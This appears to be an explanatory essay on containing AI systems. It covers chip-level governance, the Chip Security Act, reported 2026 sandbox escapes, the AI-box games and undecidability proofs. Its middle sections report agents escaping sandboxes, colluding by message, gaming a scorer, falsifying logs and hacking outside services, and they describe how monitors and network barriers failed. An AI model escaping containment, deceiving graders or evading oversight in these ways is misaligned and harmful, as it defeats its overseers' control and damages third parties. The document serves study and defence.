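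FlexHEG could also restrict what a running model may do. In what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment, a model leaves the device only in encrypted form. Only approved devices can decrypt it, and they run it only with specified safeguards in place. A stolen copy would be useless on any other device, so this goes further than measures that only slow theft.

The rules would be updatable, and a chip would stop working if it missed an update, perhaps due every three months. The power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a large majority of participating states.

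A guarantee processor can enforce only limits on what it can detect in a computation. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, a model searches for security flaws, and the chip cannot detect whether someone intends to repair the flaws or exploit them. A coding agent's destructive command also leaves the chip as ordinary text, so a sandbox is needed to restrict what the command can do.

### Aguirre's caps

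Aguirre would use this kind of hardware to keep AI below fixed limits, mainly to prevent superintelligence, which he considers uncontrollable. He proposes that governments start with two caps:

- No more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP may go into any model output, counting the training of the model.
- No model may run faster than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, so the speed cap equals about 100,000 of them running at full speed. At that rate, they would use up the total in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or 116 days.

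Developers would have to report any model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. They would begin with quarterly estimates and later attach a cryptographic proof to each output. Laws would set caps, which the chips would make harder to break. Lists of permitted connections would limit the size of clusters. Metered licences would allow a set amount of training or use before a new permission was needed. If the amounts were small, the authority could turn a model off quickly by withholding the next permission.

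A regulator can measure FLOP, but Aguirre acknowledges that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He thinks the caps, unless quite low, probably wouldn't prevent AI that could seriously disrupt society. Better algorithms would get more capability out of the same computation, so governments might have to lower the caps over time. Faster hardware would bring smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips, under the rules. The scheme could more plausibly delay the most extreme systems than permanently limit what AI can do.

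### What exists now

The basic components already exist. Phones and many other devices accept only firmware that their manufacturer has signed, and some AI chips can encrypt a computation and prove how they are configured. Aguirre argues that current AI chips contain the hardware needed for a first version of his scheme. Petrie and Aarne (2025) are more cautious in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, where they say it may be possible to write firmware that makes existing chips require occasional authorisation, though this would probably take substantial help from the chips' designers.

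FlexHEG as a whole is a proposal, but a few other parts have reached the prototype stage. Researchers have used existing encrypted-computing features to test a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype add-on that measures a chip's power use. They add that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on credible records of how a developer trained a model.

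| Mechanism | Who may run a model | What a running model may do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | Yes | Only if the licence covers particular jobs | Proposed, possibly with existing chips |
| Limit on links | No | Limits scale and speed | Proposed |
| Location check | Yes, if the chip stops in the wrong place | No | Basic tracking exists |
| FlexHEG | Yes | Yes, where the chip can recognise a violation | Proposed, with prototypes of some parts |

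Location checks have advanced furthest, because the US government wants to stop people from smuggling AI chips into China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes adding location features through firmware as a manageable technical problem, and enforcing export controls as a much messier one. But the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

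Nvidia seems to have taken a different position in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) recounts an interview in which Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review. Since December 2025, Nvidia has had a tool called Fleet Intelligence that customers use to monitor their chips and that could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia has not said whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

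### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill. The amendment would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips, to show whether anyone has illegally diverted them.

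Periodic inspections would count as a mechanism, as would statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or location checks through a landmark server, so the mechanism need not be in the chip. Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a chip that stops outside a permitted area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It also leaves out chips inside the United States, where many leading AI developers work. It would therefore help monitor who has the chips but would not create a barrier around any AI system.

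An earlier version (House Rules Committee, 2025) was stricter about location and would have required every covered chip to be fitted, before export, with a mechanism that permits location verification. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compared the committee's March 2026 version with the original bill and found that the main deadline had grown from 180 days to a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also points out that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a smuggler might have time to prepare.

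The cost to the government would be small. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates it at $12 million through 2031, enough for about ten extra employees.

The US defence bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). A former White House official quoted in the article says the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. These are ordinary legal licences, which a chip does not check. Congress had not passed the bill by 9 December but was on track to do so within days, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026).

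### Tampering

An owner with a laboratory can attack a chip in ways that a remote hacker can't. Petrie and Aarne note that physical attacks can make some existing devices accept firmware that the manufacturer didn't sign. A licence that depends only on firmware would therefore stop a careless or law-abiding owner more reliably than a determined state.

FlexHEG uses an enclosure with sensors to guard against tampering. If the sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secret keys, and it could also disable the chip permanently. A separate circuit does this so that nobody can trigger it remotely. An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering may be enough for checking what a chip has already done, because inspectors can look for those signs. A promise about what the chip will do in the future needs an enclosure that responds to tampering, because otherwise the owner could openly break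 the promise by removing the guarantee processor.

The number of chips also makes physical tampering harder, because someone training a frontier model would have to alter thousands of devices by hand without damaging them or attracting notice. A software flaw that works on every chip would be far worse, because the owner could exploit it at scale. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions would need occasional physical inspections.

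An AI system running on the chip is in a weaker position than the owner because it cannot open the enclosure. To get around the limits, it would need a flaw in the firmware, access to the licensing authority's computers, or a person willing to help. The authority's computers would therefore need strong barriers.

### Old chips and long lead times

New circuits can't be added to a chip that somebody has already bought, whatever the law requires. Petrie and Aarne discuss fitting existing machines with extra hardware, which is quicker but easier for an owner to detach, and changing their firmware, which is quicker still but relies on whatever security the chip already has. Both methods need the cooperation of owners who may be unwilling, either to let somebody fit the hardware or to install the update.

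The alternative is to wait for the old chips to become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne estimate that redesigning all the leading chips would take 1–4 years. After a new generation comes out, the previous one remains useful for frontier development for another 2.7–3.9 years, so the whole process would take 3.7–7.9 years. If manufacturers began the redesign in January 2027, unrestricted chips would drop out of frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034, or later if growth in computing power slowed.

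That is a serious problem for anyone who expects dangerous systems sooner. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They therefore propose starting with firmware and add-on hardware while better designs are in development. This order seems right to me, but it means relying on the weakest versions during the years when the restrictions might first matter.

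Old chips would still work after the changeover. They would be too slow to compete at the frontier, but they could run models that had been at the frontier a few years before. Petrie and colleagues accept that chip-level limits can govern only the AI that needs the most computation, and that conventional intelligence work would have to deal with the rest.

### Surveillance and the signing key

A government that tracks chips learns something about their owners. Aguirre responds to this privacy concern by arguing that his scheme would affect only a few large companies and clusters, that the chips would report usage figures without exposing data or models, and that anyone could inspect the reporting software. FlexHEG's receipts would reveal even less. FlexHEG was originally meant to work without any authority needing to know where a chip was or who owned it, but Petrie and colleagues concluded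 that this was unrealistic, at least at first, because inspectors need a list of places to visit.

Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department keep such a list, with the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Rehman wants to make the list mandatory because it could later help verify a treaty. That is a good argument for keeping it, but it also shows how a record officials create to catch smugglers can acquire other uses.

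The signing key is a bigger worry. Whoever controls it can shut down a competitor, a critic or another country's AI industry by not renewing their chips' licences. A thief with the key could license any chip, and if the authority lost it, chips would stop as their licences ran out.

Splitting the power among several signers helps, but the rule for combining signatures matters. Suppose five governments can sign:

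- If one signature is enough, no government can shut down another's chips, but any of them can keep a dangerous system running.
- If all five must sign, each can shut down everyone's chips.
- If three must sign, it takes three to keep a chip running and three to stop it.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest a baseline of permitted uses that no authority could revoke. A chip without a licence could still work in a small cluster, or run models that the authorities had approved in advance. This would protect ordinary users from arbitrary shutdowns. However, the authorities could not reliably correct a mistake in the baseline, and an approved model might turn out to be dangerous years later.

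The mildest option is to use the hardware only to verify what owners have done and leave any punishment to courts and governments. This would give nobody an off-switch, but the chip would not prevent violations.

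## How have barriers held up in practice?

Hardly anyone has built the chip-level limits described above, so the track record comes from barriers around networks and machines. In 2026, AI developers published detailed accounts of several failures of these barriers.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented failure happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can break into software by exploiting its flaws. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of what followed, though agents running the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

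Each agent worked in its own container, a lightweight sandbox that shares the core of its host's operating system. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through a package service, a server inside OpenAI's research environment that downloaded software libraries from the internet. OpenAI also intended the agents to have no contact with one another.

Both separations depended on the package service. Flaws in it let agents reach the internet, and because they all used the same server, they could leave each other messages there. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. The technical report from OpenAI gives this sequence:

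| Date | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other messages and reached the internet during training runs | An internal team noticed, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not learn how serious it was |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
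| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff rebuilt it, blocked the flaws they knew of and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Nobody noticed |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led to an investigation, and OpenAI stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face |

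OpenAI took 11 days to detect the July escape. Agents had first reached the internet through the package service 55 days before the company connected them to the attack. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of research models had been shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version.

At Hugging Face, agents ran their own code on 41 dataset servers, gained full control of at least one machine, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also broke into a customer's container on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used someone's account on another service to store material for the attack. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

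One layer, OpenAI's network controls, worked for a time. On 9 July, the controls blocked an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its container and was trying to reach the internet. The agent then got out through the package service, which the controls allowed it to use.

OpenAI brought in outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to get a passing score on tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible. They soon worked out answers that would have passed, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had found them, so they kept looking for ways to deceive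 it and gained nothing from the attack.

OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company estimates that its newer monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and they had let the test continue after the alert in June.

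### Anthropic's review and AISI's test

In response to the news from OpenAI, Anthropic checked its own records. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*, Anthropic found that several Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and broken into three organisations. One of the models had also tried to access money without authorisation and placed malicious code in a software repository. The damage appears to have been limited.

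The earliest of these cases dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. Anthropic might have missed it for much longer if another company had not had a more conspicuous accident.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident from a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. The institute had given the model live internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so the model did not need to break through a network barrier. Barriers do not address harmful actions like these, which fall within the access testers have granted.

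### The run of 20 September

After the July incident, OpenAI tightened its network controls and paused some of its training for two weeks. Under new rules, its monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

*What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) uses OpenAI's incident report to describe a training run on 20 September. The model's task was to identify a blogger from biographical details and clues. It was in a sandbox without access to the live internet, and its search tool kept returning irrelevant material. The sandbox blocked its attempts to use public search engines, but the model contacted a public chatbot through one supporting network service that was still reachable.

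After a successful trial, the model sent the chatbot 18 questions. Fourteen contained clues about the blogger, and four were about how to search the web, open websites or find another way out of the sandbox. Most of the replies were useless, and the model told its user that it could not identify the blogger.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member was investigating three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, stopping the run took about five times the limit.

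The harm seems to have been negligible, since the clues came from a public blog post. But two and a half hours is about a fifth of the time the July agents needed to get from one Hugging Face server to several clusters. A more successful escape could have done a lot of damage before anyone stopped it.

OpenAI had justified the run with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. In it, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach it, and the monitor detected the connection. But the logs contained other successful connections that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were, sometimes because the model had learned nothing useful from them. OpenAI had also set a separate detector of unusual traffic to ignore the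 environment where the run took place.

OpenAI paused training a second time because the upgrades it had made after July had proved insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). The company also abandoned this model's training run and planned to start a new one. Penalising the model for such behaviour during training had not prevented it.

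### OpenAI's test of its own barriers

In October, OpenAI reported on using its strongest models to attack the environments where it trains and tests new ones. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" for the models, with several layers of isolation around it. The attacking agents still escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. They did so by exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026).

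The agents had advantages that an ordinary agent lacks. They were assigned to look for a way out, whereas the model in the September run had a different task and turned to the barrier when its search tool failed. OpenAI also used its most capable models and gave them a large amount of computing power. The results therefore show that ways out existed, but are weak evidence of how often a model in normal training would find one.

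A test like this is still one of the better kinds of evidence, because OpenAI could fix the weaknesses the agents found before it resumed frontier training. But the test cannot show that no routes remain. OpenAI had also attacked its own research environments to test them during the August pause, and that testing either missed the route the model used in September or did not cover it.

### Blocked tasks

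In OpenAI's cases, the trouble usually began when an agent could not do its task in the intended way. In May, agents needed files they had no permitted way to fetch. In September, the search tool returned nothing useful. In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that another internal model had tried to reach the internet after its sandbox's approved connection failed.

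According to the July figures, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. OpenAI also found that some agents had learned to probe their surroundings during earlier training, particularly when the tools they expected were missing or broken, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

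A barrier works the same way whatever a system's goal is, but the goal strongly affects how often the system tests the barrier. A developer who blocks the internet and leaves an agent with an impossible task gives it a reason to look for flaws in the barrier. A well-stocked local copy of the online material the agent needs would remove some of that incentive. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely.

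### Which barriers failed

Most of the barriers that failed were software sandboxes, and in every case there was some connection to the outside:

| Case | Main barrier | Connection to the outside |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Containers and network controls | Package service that could reach the internet |
| Anthropic, from April | Supposedly sealed test environments | Some route to the internet |
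| AISI, July | None between the model and the internet | Live internet access, by design |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training sandbox | Supporting network service |
| OpenAI's own test | Hardened virtual machines and network isolation | Paths that the attacking agents found |
| OpenAI, reported in November | Sandbox with an approved connection | Approved connection, which had stopped working |

None of these is known to have been a true air gap. Anthropic's cases are the least clear, because its environments were supposed to be sealed. But the models reached the internet, so the machines must have had a connection that somebody overlooked or misunderstood.

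However, air gaps have a good record partly because of how they are defined. If a system gets onto the internet from a room that everyone believed was disconnected, investigators will find a forgotten connection and conclude that the room was never air-gapped. The practical risk is that a developer wrongly believes it has an air gap, and Anthropic's experience shows that developers can be wrong about isolation for months.

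### Are sandboxes enough?

After the September run, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, harshly criticized OpenAI's security work in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). An internal team had seen the agents' messages in late May and done nothing. When staff rebuilt the package service in July, they left a weeks-old, publicly known flaw in the operating system. OpenAI reports that agents used a flaw of this kind on 19 July to take over the machine they were running on.

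This criticism suggests that a better-run sandbox would have held up better. Ordinary maintenance would have removed the known flaw, and a prompt response in May might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But maintenance would not have fixed the flaws in the package service that the agents were the first to discover.

Green's more fundamental objection concerns messages between agents. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions that changed what the recipients did. Personal assistants that exchange email and share documents could do the same. A message that can hijack an agent and make it pass the message on is a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. Green adds that OpenAI has shown that models will pass on such messages, but that nobody has seen such a worm in the wild.

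The July messages support part of this argument. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. But these agents had similar tasks and a common interest in cheating, and some still refused to take part. A worm would have to persuade agents working for strangers, which might be harder.

If Green is right, a stronger sandbox would not solve this problem. The instructions arrive by email, a channel the agent is supposed to have, like the legitimate channels in Lampson's analysis of confinement. A developer would have to restrict who can write to the agent, or train it to distrust the messages it receives.

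Other specialists doubt that ordinary sandboxes can contain the software inside them. "Containers don't contain," according to iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, because the operating-system kernel they share with the host has flaws. The tester Schneier quoted reached a similar conclusion about off-the-shelf virtual machines.

Several security experts called for air gaps within days of OpenAI's disclosure. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, head of cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, as saying that "you need true air gap so that these agents can't jump". Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl said developers should "definitely" consider one. Both work for companies that sell security services, and they spoke a month before OpenAI published its technical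 report.

Their advice still fits later reports. An air gap would have removed the routes that agents took to the internet in July and September, including those that depended on flaws nobody knew about. An air gap seems especially well suited to tests like ExploitGym, where developers remove a model's safeguards, ask it to attack software, and can copy in most of the necessary files beforehand.

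Even inside an air-gapped network, the agents could have used the same package service to exchange messages, and they could still have taken over OpenAI's research cluster. An air gap around a whole laboratory keeps damage from spreading outside it but not within it, so the developer still needs barriers between the machines. AISI's testers and a company selling an online coding agent could not use an air gap without giving up the live access they wanted.

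### Gaps in the record

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because developers report the escapes they find but rarely say how many runs stayed confined. For the July case, METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that exchanged messages were a small minority. But that fraction doesn't measure how likely a barrier is to fail, because an agent that found a way past it could tell hundreds of others.

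The more agents try to escape a sandbox, the more likely it is that one will succeed. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% among 10,000 agents and about 95% among 30,000. A sandbox that seems excellent in a trial with a hundred agents could therefore fail in almost every large test.

Undetected escapes are even harder to estimate. Anthropic found its cases only when it looked for them, and Green notes that outside investigators keep finding more traces of agents' activity on public websites. The known harm has also grown. About a week after OpenAI disclosed the July incident, it raised the number of compromised services to four. In September, Fortune reported that rogue OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

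Even the outside investigation of the July incident was narrow. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official start as 26 June, but says nearly all the transcripts it reviewed came from 7 July or later. The takeover of OpenAI's own cluster was therefore outside the investigation's scope. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the material. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though OpenAI says the attempts it saw did not affect the logs its monitors use.

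The cases also cannot show how a stricter barrier would have performed. The lack of known air-gap failures would be strong evidence that air gaps work if developers had run thousands of highly capable agents behind them, but developers have not published how many they have run this way. None of the 2026 cases tested whether agents that found no network route would give up or focus on the files and people that cross the gap.

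## Could a barrier hold against a system far more capable than people?

The 2026 cases don't show whether barriers would hold against superintelligence, meaning a system that thinks far better than people in almost every field. *The Power of Intelligence* defines the term more strictly, as something with unlimited ability to think that still has to obey the laws of physics. Nobody has put a barrier around such a system, so the debate relies on arguments and a few role-plays. Pessimism is common, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier judgement that researchers generally consider confinement impossible to maintain. But the arguments for that view vary widely in quality, and one of the best known proves much less than its title suggests.

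### Persuading the gatekeeper

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would make the people guarding it want to release it. Some of his contemporaries wanted to keep a powerful AI on sealed hardware, with one text channel to programmers who could always refuse to let it out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private chat with people who disagreed with him.

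He wrote down most of the rules after the second game:

- The players talk for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper may not stop listening.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count, and neither do bribes or threats outside the game.
- The AI player decides the result of any test that the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one, and within the game it works.
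- The gatekeeper has sole authority over the release and cannot consult anybody else.
- Neither player reveals what they said unless both agree.

Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean that July, with $20. Both let him out, although each would have received the money by refusing. Other people later played the game, with mixed results. Tuxedage reports in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* that he won twice, once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* describes a loss.

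These games are weak evidence about real systems, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". There are few games, there seems to be no complete count, and winners are probably more likely to write about theirs. Yudkowsky played only against people who favoured boxing and said they could not imagine how an AI would persuade them. The secrecy rule prevents outsiders from judging whether the winning arguments would work on an operator who believed that lives were at stake.

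Some of the rules make the AI player's job harder than a real system's would be. The player is only human, has a few hours, and may not use trickery. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player describes designing nanobots that the gatekeeper's engineers checked. The player thought this would be an escape in real life, but it did not count as one under Yudkowsky's rules.

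The games do suggest that a person firmly resolved to say no can give in within an evening, which is a good reason not to let one person open a barrier. In the Guillotine design, five of seven administrators must agree to loosen a restriction. If a system had an independent 30% chance of persuading each administrator, it would persuade at least five about 3% of the time. But the real figure could be much higher, because an argument that persuades one administrator may well persuade the others.

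### The proof that nobody can check every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016 preprint; journal version 2021) that the nature of computing makes containment impossible in principle. Their argument would apply even if every gatekeeper were incorruptible.

Their proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a perfect predictor existed, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. It would run forever if predicted to stop, and stop if predicted to run forever, so the prediction would always be wrong.

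Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would also be a perfect predictor of this kind:

1. Suppose a harm-checker exists that takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running that program would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. Write a new program called HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then performs an action that harms people.
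3. T only calculates and has no contact with the outside world, so running it harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T finishes, and does none if T runs forever.
4. Ask the harm-checker about HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T finishes, and "harmless" means that it never does.
5. The harm-checker has now solved the halting problem for T and I. Since the same method works for every program and input, and Turing proved that nothing can do this, no perfect harm-checker exists.

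If a superintelligent system could run any program and had at least one harmful action available to it, no procedure could always decide correctly whether to stop it.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unsettled claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In the example, a program searches for an exception and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if the conjecture is true, so a checker would have to settle the conjecture to clear it. Running the program for a million steps reveals no problem, but a later step could still find an exception.

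The proof is sound, but it depends on an unusually demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy to stop a system when there is reason to predict harm and to let it run otherwise. A gatekeeper that blocks everything it cannot clear never lets a harmful program through, and it fails their definition only because it also blocks some harmless ones. *On Controllability of AI* notes that their result holds only for arbitrary programs.

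Pérez-Acle works out what a cautious gatekeeper can still do. For a rule such as "never open the safe", watching a program will eventually reveal any violation, but no set of mechanically checkable rules can clear every safe program. A correct rulebook *n* bits long always leaves out some safe program of about *n* bits, so lengthening the rulebook never makes it complete. However, the gatekeeper can avoid classifying everything by using a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. For a coding agent, such a list might include editing project files and running tests. The gatekeeper could then refuse an unfamiliar request without proving it dangerous.

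A checker this cautious will fail to approve some safe programs. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that runs a checker on its own code and misbehaves only if the checker approves it. An accurate checker can never approve that program, so the program always behaves well. A person can follow this reasoning and see that the program is safe, but the checker still can't approve it. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty came from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. Such cases may therefore be rare in ordinary software, but that offers little reassurance when an adversary may have written the program.

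Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a filter that works similarly. A judging program examines each output and replaces anything it does not approve with a harmless default. This works with any model that is certain to finish, which developers can ensure by stopping it after a fixed number of steps. Writing a judge that recognises harm is the hard part. Testing every possible input in advance is unrealistic, because an input of 300 bits, less than 40 characters of plain text, has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possibilities.

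An air gap removes the harmful action, so no judge is needed. HaltHarm is dangerous only because it can harm people after T finishes. The third step of the proof relies on perfect isolation when it treats T as harmless because T cannot affect the world. A real computer, unlike the mathematical object T, has power cables and a maintenance crew, but the theorem gives no reason to think that isolating one is impossible.

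Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software is correct. They reject it for superintelligence because it works only on restricted programs, whereas people would want a superintelligent system to tackle problems like epidemics and climate change. This objection seems to hold for the AI system but not for the barrier. A hypervisor or a proxy does not have to solve such problems, so engineers can keep it small and simple enough to verify.

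A more capable attacker will find existing flaws sooner, but it cannot find any in a barrier that has none. Proofs matter because even very capable testers cannot show by testing alone that a barrier has no flaws. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compares the Hugging Face break-in with the more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released that October. In both cases, a model proposed candidates and a mechanical check could show which ones worked. One working attack proves that a barrier has a flaw, but no number of failed attacks proves that it has none. Only a proof can do that, and it still depends on assumptions, such as the hardware behaving as its designers described.

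### What intelligence cannot overcome

The most hopeful argument is that even a superintelligent system could not break the laws of physics or mathematics. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, a summary of their 2025 report for RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that engineers can build reliable safeguards on the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They aim to make an attack slow, expensive and more likely to be noticed, and do not expect perfect defence.

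In the main scenario, Alice sends Bob a message that a superintelligent adversary, AIvan, tries to read. AIvan begins by looking for stored keys and eventually invents new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving their keys offline, shielding their equipment against radio signals, switching to encryption that should withstand quantum computers, and finally using a one-time pad.

A one-time pad combines a message with a truly random key of the same length, used only once. If AIvan intercepts five encrypted letters, one possible key turns them into HELLO, another turns them into NEVER, and every other five-letter text has its own key. All the keys are equally likely, so the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message except its length, however capable AIvan is. Ordinary encryption lacks this guarantee because it depends on a calculation being too slow to carry out, and a cleverer attacker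 might find a shortcut.

AIvan's remaining options are to get the key or manipulate someone who has it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", but they think persuasion is uncertain and risks exposing the attacker. Requiring several people to approve an action, or dividing a secret among them, would make persuasion even harder. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds on this idea. He wants engineers to close off the attacks that are certain to work, so that a hostile system would have to rely on uncertain ones. One of his examples is a power plant with a physical shutdown control that no cyberattack can disable.

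*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, is sceptical, partly because people have already defeated many of the recommended safeguards. The Stuxnet computer virus crossed an air gap, and an attacker can get around encryption or a shielded room by manipulating the right person. A limit on bandwidth may not help much if the attacker needs to send very little data. The commentary also argues that repeatedly re-evaluating security could take years, which would be too slow if AI capabilities grew quickly, and that even good cryptography would not protect the world's weapons, water supplies and power stations from a system that invented new science.

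This criticism is strong against the claim that existing safeguards might be enough, but weaker against the general approach. Stuxnet got into isolated buildings on drives that people carried in, not by sending a signal across the gap. A physical limit is reliable only for the route it closes, so the defender has to know the other routes. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) gives an example for bandwidth limits. A system might compress itself into a smaller program, and then the size of the original model file would no longer determine how long an escape takes.

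These limits do not make a superintelligent system weak in general. An AI that could not break encryption, for example, might still win almost every negotiation. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that hard computational problems will not prevent AI from greatly outperforming people, because small advantages in intelligence can bring disproportionate returns and an AI system could use additional resources.

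The RAND report also deals mainly with protecting infrastructure from a system that is already loose, rather than confining the system where it runs. The commentary acknowledges that this approach would have a big advantage if it worked, because it would protect against every AI system, including those that careless or malicious people run without any barriers. But it would require securing a very large number of targets, while a developer confining one system has far fewer routes to close.

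### Useful answers

Alfonseca and colleagues use a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, to illustrate complete isolation. A superintelligent system inside one might do no harm, but people would also get no benefit from it. As soon as they act on anything it produces, they open a channel from the system to the world. Vinge raised this objection to confinement. Yudkowsky's rules illustrate the same problem, because a gatekeeper who accepts a complicated blueprint for a manufacturing device has not lost the game, even if a real system could use the device to escape.

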